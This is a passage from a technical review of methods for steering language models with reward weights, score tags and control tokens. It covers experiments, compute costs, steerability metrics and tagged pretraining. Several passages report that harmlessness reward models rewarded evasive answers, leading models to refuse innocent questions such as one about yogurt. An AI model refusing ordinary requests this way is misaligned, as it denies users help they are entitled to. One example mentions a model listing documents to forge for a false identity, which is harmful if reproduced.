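The constraint represents the conflict between rewards. With two rewards and p = 2, the permitted targets lie inside a quarter circle, whose arc represents the Pareto front. A larger p moves the arc closer to the corner where both targets equal 1, which means assuming less conflict.

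Higher targets always increase the sum, so the best solution lies on the arc. At that point, shifting a little from one reward to another can bring no gain. The benefit of raising each target, wᵢ, must therefore be in the same proportion to its cost under the constraint, p · zᵢᵖ⁻¹, for every reward. It follows that zᵢ is proportional to wᵢ raised to the power 1/(p − 1). Choosing the constant so that the zᵢᵖ add up to one gives

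zᵢ = wᵢ^(1/(p−1)) / (Σⱼ wⱼ^(p/(p−1)))^(1/p)

At p = 2, each target is its weight divided by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. As p goes to infinity, the constraint only requires that no target exceed 1, so the solution sets every target to 1 regardless of the user's weights. To make the weights matter again, Yang and colleagues used a rule of thumb in their main experiments. With N rewards, the target is 1 if the weight is at least 1/N, and N · wᵢ otherwise.

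| Weights | Targets equal to weights | Formula with p = 2 | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.71 and 0.71 | 1 and 1 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.92 and 0.39 | 1 and 0.6 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.99 and 0.11 | 1 and 0.2 |

In the experiments, the last two columns worked about equally well, and both beat the first. But the derivation makes the choice look more principled than it is, because the shape of the arc is an assumption, not a measurement of which scores the model can reach.

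The targets were also extreme, since a target of 1 meant a score about four standard deviations above average. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about five of 160,000 answers would score that high on one reward, and practically none would on both. A user with equal weights therefore requests something the model has never seen. The numbers in the prompt indicate which direction to push the output, and nobody expects the output to match them. Users of the Decision Transformer request impossible returns in much the same way.

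### Results and later comparisons

Yang and colleagues compared their model with two ways of using reinforcement learning. One trains a separate model for every set of weights, and they did this for five sets. The other, Rewarded Soups, trains one model per reward and then averages the models' parameters according to the user's weights. In tests with two rewards at a time, Rewards-in-Context offered better compromises than either, for both assistant answers and summaries of Reddit posts. It was also much cheaper:

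| Method | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| Separate RLHF model for each of five weightings | 1,477 |
| Rewarded Soups | 623 |
| Rewards-in-Context, existing data only | 54 |
| Rewards-in-Context, two rounds of its own samples | 153 |

The comparison on summaries was slightly uneven. Rewards-in-Context started from the base model, whose summaries were already faithful to the posts. Both reinforcement learning methods started from a version of that model whose summaries had become less faithful after supervised fine-tuning on preferred summaries.

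An answer could also score high without being what a user would want. In one published example, a person asks how to get a job as a bank teller under a false identity. The model listed the documents to forge when all the weight was on helpfulness, but when all the weight was on harmlessness, it replied that it wasn't sure it understood the question and asked for an explanation. The reward model for harmlessness evidently gave high scores to evasive answers, and the language model learned to produce them.

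Other groups have since tested Rewards-in-Context mainly as a baseline for their own methods, which tend to outperform it. In *UC-MOA*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that language models interpret exact numbers poorly, so prompts full of decimals make control unreliable. They first train a library of functions, each of which combines a set of reward scores into one overall value to represent a different taste. They then tag each training answer with the function that ranks it highest relative to other answers. The language model learns these tags by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and a user's weights select a tag at run time. Cheng and colleagues report better compromises than earlier methods and more satisfied users. This fits with what Prabhumoye and colleagues found, that two-value toxicity labels worked better than exact scores. However, users can choose only among the tastes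 in the library.

In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) also included Rewards-in-Context in their comparisons. They report that a policy trained by reinforcement learning on preference weights performed much better than other single-model methods. They also point out that both SteerLM and Rewards-in-Context require knowing the range of each reward in advance.

### Combinations the model has hardly seen

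Suppose a dataset holds 100,000 answers, of which 10% are funny and 10% are legally precise. If the two traits are independent, 1,000 answers have both. If only one funny answer in 100 is also precise, the number falls to 100, even though the correlation between the traits is only −0.1. A weak negative correlation can therefore remove nine tenths of the examples a model needs. Adding traits makes the problem worse even when they are independent. Five independent traits at 10% each would occur together in only about one of the 100,000 answers.

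The training loss barely penalizes a model for handling such cases badly. The 100 answers that are both funny and precise make up 0.1% of the data, so a model that ignored one of the two tags on all of them would have almost the same average loss.

A request for a rare combination of tags can still succeed if the model has learned what each tag does independently of the others, as CTRL apparently had when it wrote bilingual diet advice. But training doesn't force a model to learn the tags separately. The model may instead follow the tag with the stronger effect, or give the most common kind of answer that roughly fits.

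Yang and colleagues ran into this with rewards that usually rise together. They trained a model on two scores for summaries, length and reading difficulty, which had a correlation of 0.35. The results showed no clear range of compromises. They suggest that the model had learned to follow mainly one of the scores. Long summaries also tended to be hard to read, so the two scores gave the model much of the same information. Summaries that are long but easy, or short but difficult, were rare, yet a user with two separate controls would expect to get them.

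Generating and relabelling can fill such gaps only if the model sometimes produces the combination by chance. If one in 1,000 generated answers is both funny and precise, 20,000 answers yield about 20 new examples. If the model never produces one, relabelling only adds more examples of combinations already in the data.

### Tags that combine on a frozen model

*MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) handles combinations by training on them directly. The method is meant to let developers switch safety rules on and off for different users, such as children. The researchers chose five topics (addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex) and wrote requests that mainstream assistants normally answer. For each topic, they trained up to five control tokens, which are lists of numbers that take the place of words at the start of the prompt but don't correspond to any word. The language model's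 own parameters stay frozen, so with Llama 3.1 8B, training five tokens for a topic changes only about 20,500 numbers.

The tokens should make the model refuse when a request falls under an active topic. For any other request, they should leave its output unchanged, so the training penalizes the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the tokens. Peng and colleagues trained the tokens in every combination. To limit the total training data, they gave each size of combination (one topic, two topics and so on) a fixed amount of data and divided it among the combinations of that size.

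They compared this with a written instruction listing the forbidden topics and with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The figures are for Llama 3.1 8B. The first number in each cell is the percentage of forbidden requests that the model refused, and the second is the percentage of permitted requests that it refused by mistake:

| Active topics | Written instruction | Supervised fine-tuning | MOSAIC, five tokens per topic |
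|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7 / 10.2 | 99.4 / 7.3 | 99.8 / 4.3 |
| 2 | 62.0 / 13.6 | 99.5 / 6.6 | 99.8 / 4.3 |
| 3 | 51.7 / 11.2 | 98.3 / 6.3 | 100.0 / 2.0 |
| 4 | 44.5 / 13.9 | 98.9 / 6.1 | 100.0 / 1.8 |

The written instruction became less effective as the list of topics grew, while the learned tokens did not. The tokens also barely changed the model's MMLU score.

Training on combinations of topics was essential. When Peng and colleagues trained each topic's tokens separately and then combined them, the refusal rate fell to around 50% with two topics and 33% with three, as would be expected if only one topic's tokens had any effect. Developers could still add topics later. When Peng and colleagues trained tokens for a third topic while keeping those for the first two fixed, the model still refused 99.4% of forbidden requests.

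These tags are easier to combine than scores because each one is either on or off and all of them call for the same behavior. When the rules for alcohol and betting are both active, a question about betting odds requires only the betting tags to work, whereas an answer that must be both funny and legally precise has to satisfy two conditions at once. The tests also used the same combinations as the training, so they don't show how well the tags would work in a combination left out of training.

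### How to measure control

A model can do well on one test of control and badly on another, so a claim that a model is controllable depends on which test it passed. The main ones are:

| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Monotonic response | Does a higher requested score always produce a higher average score? |
| Match | How close is the score obtained to the score requested? |
| Side effects | Do the other attributes stay where they were? |
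| Unseen combinations | Does control hold for combinations left out of training? |
| Hypervolume | How good are the best compromises on offer? |

The measured toxicity of SteerLM's outputs rises monotonically with the requested score, but its range is too narrow to match the requested scores well. SteerLM and Perspective API use different scales, so a requested 9 shouldn't be expected to measure exactly 1.0, but a useful control would cover more of Perspective API's range.

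Hypervolume is a standard measure for methods that offer a range of compromises, and with two rewards it is an area. In the earlier example, the three best answers have scores for helpfulness and brevity of (5, 1), (4, 4) and (2, 5). A rectangle extends to each answer from a reference point that represents a bad outcome, here (0, 0), and the hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together. For helpfulness from 0 to 2, the highest rectangle reaches 5, which gives an area of 10. From 2 to 4 it reaches 4, which adds 8, and from 4 to 5 it reaches 1, which adds 1. The hypervolume is 19, out of a possible 25. Without the short explanation at (4, 4), it would be 13. The rambling hint at (2, 2) adds nothing, because the other rectangles already cover its rectangle.

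The hypervolume depends on the reference point. If the reference point were (1, 1), the hypervolume would be 10, and the full explanation at (5, 1) would contribute nothing. Hypervolumes from two studies are comparable only if both use the same rewards, scales and reference point.

Hypervolume also doesn't measure whether the model gave users what they requested. A model that gave the one-line hint to users who wanted detail, and the full explanation to users who wanted brevity, would still score 19. Yang and colleagues judged Rewards-in-Context mainly by how far out its front lay, which has the same limitation, but they also marked which weights produced each point.

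### Side effects and missed targets

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, developed a way to separate two kinds of error. They asked models to rewrite texts and measured four attributes before and after: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary, and length. Each attribute runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a text starts at 0.5 for both difficulty and formality, and the user wants difficulty at 0.8 with formality unchanged. The model returns a text with 0.7 for both. Three numbers describe the result:

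- The steering error is the distance between the request (0.8, 0.5) and the result (0.7, 0.7), which is 0.22.
- Miscalibration is the shortfall or excess in the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. Here it is 0.1 / 0.3, or 0.33.
- The side effect is the movement in directions nobody requested, divided by the total movement. Here it is 0.2 / 0.28, or 0.71.

Chang and colleagues applied this to models from OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3. They used ordinary instructions such as "make this slightly more formal". The results show how much control a developer gets without special training. They are only indirect evidence about SteerLM and its successors, because none of the tested models had been trained on score tags.

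Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest side effects, with a median of 0.718. As in the example above, its texts moved about as far in unrequested directions as in the requested one. Larger models were better calibrated, but their side effects were hardly smaller. When asked to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3 70B also made it more formal. Requests that went against this tendency, such as "harder to read and less formal", had a median steering error of 0.535, compared with 0.404 for requests that went along with it. This is the same problem with rare combinations, although these models learned the association without any tags.

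Telling a model to leave everything else unchanged did not solve the problem. Generating several versions and keeping the best one helped more. With four attempts, the small Llama 3.1 8B had a median error of 0.404, slightly better than GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one attempt. The small model could therefore already produce suitable texts but rarely did so on the first try, which is a problem fine-tuning should help with.

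Chang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the 8B model to reduce its steering error on two attributes, difficulty and formality. The average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, and miscalibration fell from 0.986 to 0.294. Side effects rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. The starting figure was artificially low because the model had returned 13% of the texts unchanged before this training, and an unchanged text has no side effects.

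Each training request changed only one attribute, so requests to change both tested unseen combinations. Before training, side effects were worse when the two changes went against the usual association (0.330) than when they followed it (0.216). After training, the figures were almost equal, at 0.317 and 0.322 respectively. Chang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model had learned to control the attributes more independently, but nearly all of the narrowing came from worse side effects on requests that followed the association.

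## Can reinforcement learning produce one model for many preference weightings?

Reinforcement learning can train one model to serve many preference weightings, at least for two or three rewards. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, such a model balanced the rewards as well as separate models trained for each weighting, using less than a tenth of the computing time. The main studies of this approach start from ordinary pretrained models, so they show what fine-tuning alone can achieve. None compares this approach with conditioning from the start of pretraining.

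### One training step

To train one model for many weightings, developers draw random weights for each prompt, show them to the model, and use them to score its answer. Training maximizes

J(π) = E[w₁ · r₁(x, y) + … + wₙ · rₙ(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π₀)

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, and wᵢ is the weight of reward rᵢ. The average runs over weightings as well as prompts and answers, so the model does well only if its answers suit whichever weights it receives.

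One step with two rewards, helpfulness and brevity, might go like this:

1. The program draws weights of 70% and 30% and puts "Be 70% helpful, 30% brief" in front of a question.
2. The model writes two answers, a full explanation and a one-line hint.
3. The reward models give the explanation 5 for helpfulness and 1 for brevity, and the hint 2 and 5. With these weights, the explanation is worth 3.8 and the hint 2.9.
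4. The average is 3.35, so the update makes the explanation more likely after this prompt and the hint less likely.

If the program later draws weights of 20% and 80% for the same question, the explanation gets a reward of 1.8 and the hint gets 4.4, so the update favors the hint instead. The model can fit both updates only if its answers depend on the weights. In practice, each training step covers dozens of prompts, usually with one answer each, and compares each answer's reward with a learned prediction of that reward.

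Unlike ordinary supervised fine-tuning, this gives the model feedback on whether its own answers fit the condition.

Weighted sums of rewards can't select every answer on the Pareto front. Suppose two extreme answers score (5, 1) and (1, 5), and a compromise scores (2.9, 2.9). The compromise is on the Pareto front because neither extreme beats it on both rewards. But for any weights that sum to 1, the compromise has a weighted score of 2.9, while at least one extreme scores 3.0 or more, so no weighting selects the compromise. A user could still request it directly with target scores.

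### Separate models and averaged models

Running RLHF separately for each weighting produces models that don't need the weighting as input, but the number of runs grows quickly with the number of rewards. Steps of 10% give 11 weightings for two rewards and 66 for three.

Rewarded Soups, a method from 2023, needs only one run per reward. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two specialized models, the model for a given weighting is

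θ(w) = w₁ · θ₁ + w₂ · θ₂

Averaging the parameters of two neural networks often works if both were fine-tuned from the same starting point, but otherwise it normally produces a model that doesn't work. A later version of the method, Bone Soups, trains each model on a mixture of the rewards, such as 70% of one and 30% of the other, and then averages the models' parameters.

The formula for the optimum of RLHF gives some reason to expect mixing to work. The ideal specialist for reward i gives each text a probability proportional to π₀ · exp(rᵢ/β). Raising each specialist's probability to the power of its weight and multiplying the results gives π₀ · exp((w₁r₁ + w₂r₂)/β), which is the ideal model for that weighting. But real specialists only approximate the ideal, and small errors can spoil the mixture when one of them gives a text almost no probability. Rewarded Soups averages parameters rather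 than probabilities, so the argument applies to it only loosely.

Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Language Policy*, give a simple case in which mixing fails. A model can produce three outputs, and there is no KL penalty:

| Output | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Value at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The specialist for reward 1 always produces A, and the specialist for reward 2 always produces B. C is the best output for a user who weights the two rewards equally, but neither specialist produces it, so mixing their probabilities can't produce it either. Wang and colleagues tried Rewarded Soups on this problem and it also failed to find C, while a model trained on intermediate weightings found it.

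### Conditioning through the parameters

Conditional Language Policy, which Wang and colleagues developed at Google, uses the same averaging formula as Rewarded Soups but trains the averaged model directly. It keeps one copy of the parameters for each reward. At every training step, it samples a weighting of the rewards, averages the copies with those weights, generates an answer with the averaged model, and updates all the copies to increase the weighted reward.

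The formula multiplies each copy by its weight, so the copy's gradient is multiplied by the same weight. With weights of 90% and 10%, the first copy's gradient is nine times as large as the second's. Each copy therefore learns mostly from the steps in which its own reward had a high weight, while also learning to work as part of an average.

Copying a whole model for each reward takes a lot of memory, so Wang and colleagues also tried copying only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, or only the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into scores for the next token. Copying the attention layers added a fifth as much memory as copying the whole model and worked nearly as well, but copying the final layer gave a much narrower range of behavior.

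The method can also let the user set the strength of the KL penalty. In one test with a single reward, changing this setting moved the model smoothly from its original behavior to that of the most heavily fine-tuned version.

Most of the experiments used Google's T5 models to summarize news articles. The rewards measured a summary's factual consistency with the article, its similarity to a reference summary, and its quality according to a learned model. Factual consistency favored short summaries, while the other two favored longer ones. The full and attention versions generally offered better compromises than Rewarded Soups. They also generally offered a wider and more even range of compromises than a model that received the weights in its prompt. Rewarded Soups was better when all the weight was on one of three rewards, in which case it used the specialist for that reward.

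The prompted model often produced good summaries, but they changed too little with the weights. Wang and colleagues found that how much they changed depended on the amount of training and model size. The full and attention versions responded well to the weights after 10,000 steps. The prompted model took 60,000 steps to become steerable, and was still less steerable than the full version. At 60 million parameters, prompting gave nearly the same result at every weighting, but at 770 million it gave a much wider range. They also note that results can depend on how the prompt expresses the weights.

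A likely reason is that the averaging formula applies the weights directly, while a prompted model has to learn what the numbers mean. If so, the disadvantage should be smaller for models that already follow written instructions well. Lee and colleagues later put the weights in the prompt of a 7-billion-parameter model and got a wide range of behavior.

### A single control for risk

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the same ways of supplying a condition, but the condition was a single setting instead of several weights. The user chooses a risk level α, and the model is trained to raise the average reward of the worst fraction α of its answers. Suppose nine of ten answers to a prompt score 9 and the tenth scores −5. The overall average is 7.6, the average of the worst half is 6.2, and the average of the worst tenth is −5. A low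 α therefore gives more weight to rare, severe failures.

Most of the reported results are for Pythia-70M, a very small open model. Liu and colleagues trained it on five risk levels from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested it on four levels in between. They supplied the level through the prompt, the attention layers or the final layer. Both kinds of parameter conditioning beat prompting, which agrees with the earlier results for small models. The attention version was only slightly better than the final-layer version, so the large gap between them in the summarization experiments may not apply to other tasks.

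They also compared the conditioned model with separately trained ones. These are the scores on a safety task, where higher is better and each column averages the worst fraction α of answers:

| Model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each tested level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| One conditioned model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |
| One model trained only at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
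| One model trained only at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Untrained model with the level in its prompt | 0.98 | 1.17 | 1.46 | 1.63 |

The conditioned model nearly matches the separate models and takes only about 8% longer to train than a single fixed model. But the fixed model trained at α = 0.1 does almost as well at every level, falling short by less than the variation between training runs (about 0.2). The levels conflict little on this task, so adding a control could not improve results much.

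Writing positive film reviews involved a clearer trade-off. At α = 0.8, the strictest fixed model scored 0.79 and the conditioned model scored 0.90, but scores varied between runs by more than this difference. According to Liu and colleagues, one conditioned model could also perform about as well as separate ones in tests with larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B.

Commercial systems already offer a different kind of single control, a setting for reasoning effort. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025, accept a low, medium or high setting in the system prompt and reason for longer at higher settings. OpenAI and Anthropic offer similar settings for their commercial models. These settings let users trade speed and cost against answer quality, but only in a few steps, and they don't let users trade helpfulness against harmlessness or humor.

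### Should the rewards match the weights?

A weight of 60% can mean that a reward matters more than the others, or that the user wants 60% of the result to be of that kind. He et al. illustrate the difference with a game in which an agent has 200 turns to fish or gather wood, with a 50% chance of success each time. However it divides its turns, it collects about 100 items.

Suppose wood has a weight of 60% and fish 40%. An agent that gathers 100 pieces of wood gets a weighted reward of 60, while one that gathers 60 pieces of wood and 40 fish gets 52. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the weighted reward therefore favors gathering only wood. In the paper's experiments, agents trained this way tended to concentrate on one item.

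Their method, Multi-Objective Control, adds a penalty to keep the rewards close to the weights. It maximizes

c₁ · (w₁J₁ + … + wₙJₙ) − c₂ · max(0, D − 0.1)

where Jᵢ is the ordinary RLHF objective for reward i, and D is the mean squared difference between the average rewards and the weights. The penalty applies only when D exceeds 0.1. The program recalculates c₁ and c₂ at each step, looking for an update that improves both parts. An exact calculation would require several extra passes through the network, so He and colleagues use an approximation based on quantities that the training already computes. This let them fine-tune Llama 2 7B on a single workstation GPU. In the game, one agent trained with the penalty collected wood and fish in close to the requested proportions.

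The language model experiment used the same assistant data and rewards as Rewards-in-Context and compared the two methods. Kendall's tau measures rank agreement. It equals 1 when the results fall in exactly the order specified by the weights, and about 0 when there is no relationship. Higher values are better for both Kendall's tau and hypervolume.

| Rewards | Measure | Multi-Objective Control | Rewards-in-Context |
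|---|---|---|---|
| Humor, helpfulness | Rank agreement | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Humor, helpfulness | Hypervolume | 14.18 | 6.69 |
| Harmlessness, helpfulness | Rank agreement | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Harmlessness, helpfulness | Hypervolume | 10.22 | 9.26 |
| All three | Average rank agreement | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| All three | Hypervolume | 50.33 | 27.63 |

With two rewards, separate models for five weightings also achieved perfect rank agreement, and Rewarded Soups averaged 0.98. On this measure, the new method improves on Rewards-in-Context but hardly on the older approaches. With three rewards, the new method's agreement ranged from 0.51 for helpfulness to 0.83 for harmlessness. These figures were calculated differently from those for two rewards, but they show that the model no longer reliably followed the requested order.

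The method also worked for weightings that weren't in the training set, with perfect rank agreement in all eight tests. These weightings lay between ones the model had seen, since training covered the full range in steps of 10%. The hypervolume results were less stable. For humor and helpfulness, the lead over Rewards-in-Context was more than 100% on the training weightings but only 2–21% on new ones. For harmlessness and helpfulness, it grew from 10% to 35–60%. These differences make it hard to say how much better the method is.

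When He and colleagues removed the penalty from a version based on Qwen2.5-7B, rank agreement fell from 0.96 to 0.56 and hypervolume fell from 10.9 to 6.3. The model learned almost nothing useful when they kept only the penalty.

It is less clear whether the penalty sets the right targets. Before comparing rewards with weights, the program rescales each reward so that an average answer gets 1 and each standard deviation above or below average adds or subtracts 0.5. Even a weight of 1 therefore corresponds only to an average answer, while a weight of 0.5 corresponds to an answer one standard deviation below average and a weight of 0.1 to one 1.8 standard deviations below. On its own, the penalty thus pushes above-average rewards down, especially those with low weights, while the rest of the objective pushes them up.

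This helps separate the settings, which is good for rank agreement. But someone who gives helpfulness a low weight probably doesn't want an unhelpful answer for its own sake. In one published example, a person asks how to get close to a crocodile without being bitten, and with all the weight on humor, the model recommends wearing a really big hat. Matching makes sense when weights describe proportions, as with wood and fish, but when they describe importance, a user would usually want every reward as high as the trade-off allows.

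### Which weightings should training cover?

Lee and colleagues keep the plain weighted reward but change how often each weighting appears in training. Earlier methods usually draw weightings from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates positive numbers that add up to one. With two rewards, the distribution has two parameters. Setting both to 5 puts most draws close to 50/50, setting both to 1 makes all weightings equally likely, and setting both to 0.5 makes draws near the extremes more common.

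Which weightings to train on most often depends on the rewards. On assistant data, training mostly near 50/50 worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humor and helpfulness, the same approach made the model respond almost the same way to every weighting, and training more often near the extremes restored the range of responses. Wang and colleagues had also found that their models became more steerable when training favored lopsided weightings, sometimes with a small loss in quality.

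Training for the best average can also sacrifice uncommon weightings. If a change gains one point on 90% of the weightings and loses one point on the other 10%, the average rises by 0.8. Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, therefore trains the model against an adversary that chooses the distribution of weightings. The objective is

max over π, min over α, of E[w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ], with w drawn from Dirichlet(α)

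Here α stands for the parameters of the distribution. In each round, the program tests the model on eight prompts with weightings from the current distribution. It then changes α to make low-scoring weightings more common, and trains the model on 64 prompts with weightings from the new distribution. For the adversary, the program scores each reward relative to others in the batch, so a reward with larger numbers doesn't dominate.

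The adversary picks weightings where the model scores low, but low scores aren't always a sign of poor training. In the earlier example of four answers, the best possible weighted score is 5 when all the weight is on helpfulness or brevity, but only 4 at 50/50. The adversary would therefore tend to pick weightings near 50/50 even if the model were perfect.

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with each method and tested it on BeaverTails, a dataset with many harmful requests. The table shows the results for harmlessness and helpfulness, including each method's weighted reward at the weighting where it performed worst. Like MAESTRO, Panacea is a single model trained on many weightings, but it puts the preference weights into small added layers and draws them from a fixed distribution.

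| Method | GPU hours | Hypervolume | Reward at the worst weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 18.5 | 8.79 | 0.29 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.8 | 9.48 | 0.41 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.1 | 6.60 | 0.02 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 7.72 | 0.32 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 10.59 | 0.76 |

Separate models for 11 weightings took 101.9 GPU hours, and MAESTRO's results were as good or better. The compute figures contrast with those that Yang and colleagues reported, where Rewards-in-Context needed several times less compute than Rewarded Soups. The compute ranking evidently depends on the setup, including how long each method trains. The comparison did not include Multi-Objective Control, so it remains unclear which of the two 2026 methods is better.

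The adversary helped most when the rewards were humor and helpfulness, where none of the three fixed distributions covered the full range. For harmlessness and helpfulness, it improved modestly on the best fixed distribution.

Some pairs of rewards leave little to control. For summaries, the reward models for quality and faithfulness ranked answers almost independently, so improving one didn't usually require giving up the other. With this pair, MAESTRO's hypervolume was almost the same as Bone Soups' (1.48 against 1.47), and its worst weighting did less well. With a different quality reward, MAESTRO gave nearly identical summaries at every weighting, and even separately trained models differed only slightly.

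### What the model learns from the weights

A model could learn to exploit particular reward models without learning what helpfulness or harmlessness means. To check for this, Lee and colleagues rescored the existing answers with reward models that were not used in training. MAESTRO still scored highest, while Rewards-in-Context fell well behind the reinforcement learning methods.

The same test showed again that the harmlessness reward favors evasive answers. When harmlessness had a high weight, models trained on HH-RLHF refused even innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original reward model gave these refusals high scores, but the new one scored them lower. Every method had this problem, because the weights only set how much each reward counts and can't correct a reward that favors the wrong answers.

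Lee and colleagues also tested whether the model could apply weights to a new pair of rewards. They took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and gave it weights for humor and helpfulness, with a short written description of each reward. They also tried the reverse. The trained models covered a range four to five times as wide as the starting model did with the same prompts. The models had apparently learned something general about following stated weights, although each had already been trained on one of the two rewards.

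The starting model may matter as much as the method. Lee and colleagues also tried MO-ODPO, an earlier technique that puts the reward weights in the prompt, generates pairs of answers, and trains the model to prefer the one with the higher weighted reward. If the two answers are too similar, changing the weights rarely changes which one is preferred, so the model learns little about how to follow the weights. With Llama 2 7B, the results for different weights stayed close together even after further training.

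MO-ODPO's developers had reported a wide range of behavior when they updated all the parameters of PaLM 2, a larger model. Lee and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends mainly on how steerable the starting model is. Part of PaLM 2's pretraining data carried toxicity tags, which might have made the model more steerable, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to tell.

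## How much is lost when the tags are added only in fine-tuning?

Models trained with tags only in fine-tuning produce more unwanted text than models trained with them from the start of pretraining. In the best-controlled comparison, the models with late tags produced 1.4 to 1.8 times as much personal information, a moderate loss. The gap looks larger under attack or after further training, but some of it may come from other differences between the models. The evidence covers one signal at a time, nearly always a safety signal, in models with at most 1.7 billion parameters.

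### Switching to tagged text partway through

Korbak and colleagues tested late tagging with the same small models as in their from-scratch experiments. They took a standard model after 50% or 90% of its training and trained it on tagged text for the rest. The total amount of training and the order of the data batches were the same in every case.

On personal information, a score of 0.0013 means 1.3 detected items in every 1,000 characters:

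| Tags present | Tagged tokens | Score | Relative to tags throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 | 1.0 |
| Last 50% of training | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 | 1.4 |
| Last 10% of training | about 0.33 billion | 0.0023 | 1.8 |

The paper's text gives the length of the last run as 3.3 billion tokens, as does Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024). This must be a mistake, since 3.3 billion is the whole training budget. In a forum post about the paper, Korbak and colleagues give the length as 330 million.

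The paper also describes tagging throughout as "two to three times more effective" than the shorter fine-tuning run, but their scores differ by a factor of 1.8. The phrase may refer to how much each method lowered the standard model's score. If that model scored between 0.0028 and 0.0033, tagging throughout would have lowered the score two to three times as much as the fine-tuning run did. The paper doesn't define "effective", so the ratio of the scores is the safer number to use.

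Adding the tags in pretraining also gave better scores on toxicity and Python style. Korbak and colleagues single out toxicity and personal information as tasks where the gap was large. No other method of using the ratings closed the gap when applied in fine-tuning. They also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for fine-tuning, but left it out because it was not competitive with supervised fine-tuning.

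The difference was more striking under attack. On personal information, the attacking model needed ten rounds to raise the early-tagged model's score to the level the late-tagged model reached after one. Tagging throughout was always more robust than tagging only the last 10%, and usually more than tagging only the last 50%.

Even the shorter of these runs is long for fine-tuning. Korbak and colleagues cite projects in which fine-tuning took between 0.1% and 1.6% of the pretraining budget. They chose larger shares to explore the range between pretraining and fine-tuning, and found that the gap widened as the share of tagged text shrank. A typical fine-tuning run might therefore do worse than their 10% run, although they didn't test one.

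### The cost of introducing new tokens

Part of the loss occurs because the good and bad tags were new tokens. A model trained without them had no embeddings for them, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network. Korbak and colleagues started each new embedding at the average of all existing ones plus a little random noise, a standard way to limit the disruption. The models still got noticeably worse, both in their scores and in general ability, for about the first 100 million tokens of fine-tuning.

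The model took 100 million tokens to recover, which is 6% of the longer fine-tuning run but 30% of the shorter one. If a developer spent only 1% of this training budget on fine-tuning, the run would last 33 million tokens and end well before the model recovered. Large models have larger budgets, so 100 million tokens would be a much smaller share of their fine-tuning, if recovery takes no longer. Developers can also avoid adding new tokens to the vocabulary by writing the tags in ordinary words, as SteerLM does with its ratings.

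The training settings also differed between the two personal-information runs. The from-scratch run used a learning rate of 0.0005 and batches of 64 examples, while the run that added tags halfway used 0.0001 and batches of 128. The late-tagged model therefore got half as many updates per token, at one fifth the learning rate. Korbak and colleagues tuned these settings separately for each kind of run, so they did not handicap late tagging on purpose, but the smaller updates may have limited how much the model could change. The toxicity comparison is cleaner because both runs used the same settings, and the gap there was still large.

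### A tag that serves as a warning

A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and used a tag that means "potentially unsafe content". They scored web text for safety from 0 (safe) to 5, and inserted the tag only in text they classed as unsafe, at random positions, about once every 20 tokens (5%). They also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the safest model.

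The warning tag can appear anywhere in unsafe text, so the model learns p(tag | text so far), the probability that the tag comes next, whereas the good and bad tags teach it p(text | tag). In effect, the model learns to classify the safety of its own text while it learns to write.

Maini and colleagues use this probability in a decoding method called Safe Beam Search. Ordinary beam search keeps a fixed number of candidate texts, called beams. At each step it extends every beam with several likely next tokens, then keeps the extended texts with the highest overall probability. Safe Beam Search adds a filter before this last choice:

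1. Extend each beam with its most likely next tokens.
2. For every extended text, calculate the probability that the warning tag would come next.
3. Discard the half with the highest tag probabilities.
4. From the rest, keep the most probable texts as the new beams.

Suppose the text so far is "To settle the argument, he", and the search keeps two beams:

| Next word | Probability | Probability that the tag follows |
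|---|---|---|
| threatened | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| hit | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| called | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| asked | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Safe Beam Search discards "threatened" and "hit", which ordinary beam search would keep, and continues with "called" and "asked". The tag does not need to appear in the output.

The filter always removes half the candidates, however harmful they are. With a harmless prompt it may throw away the best wording, and when every continuation is harmful it still keeps the less suspicious half. It is also slow, because the model has to process every candidate one step ahead.

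### Attack success after harmless training

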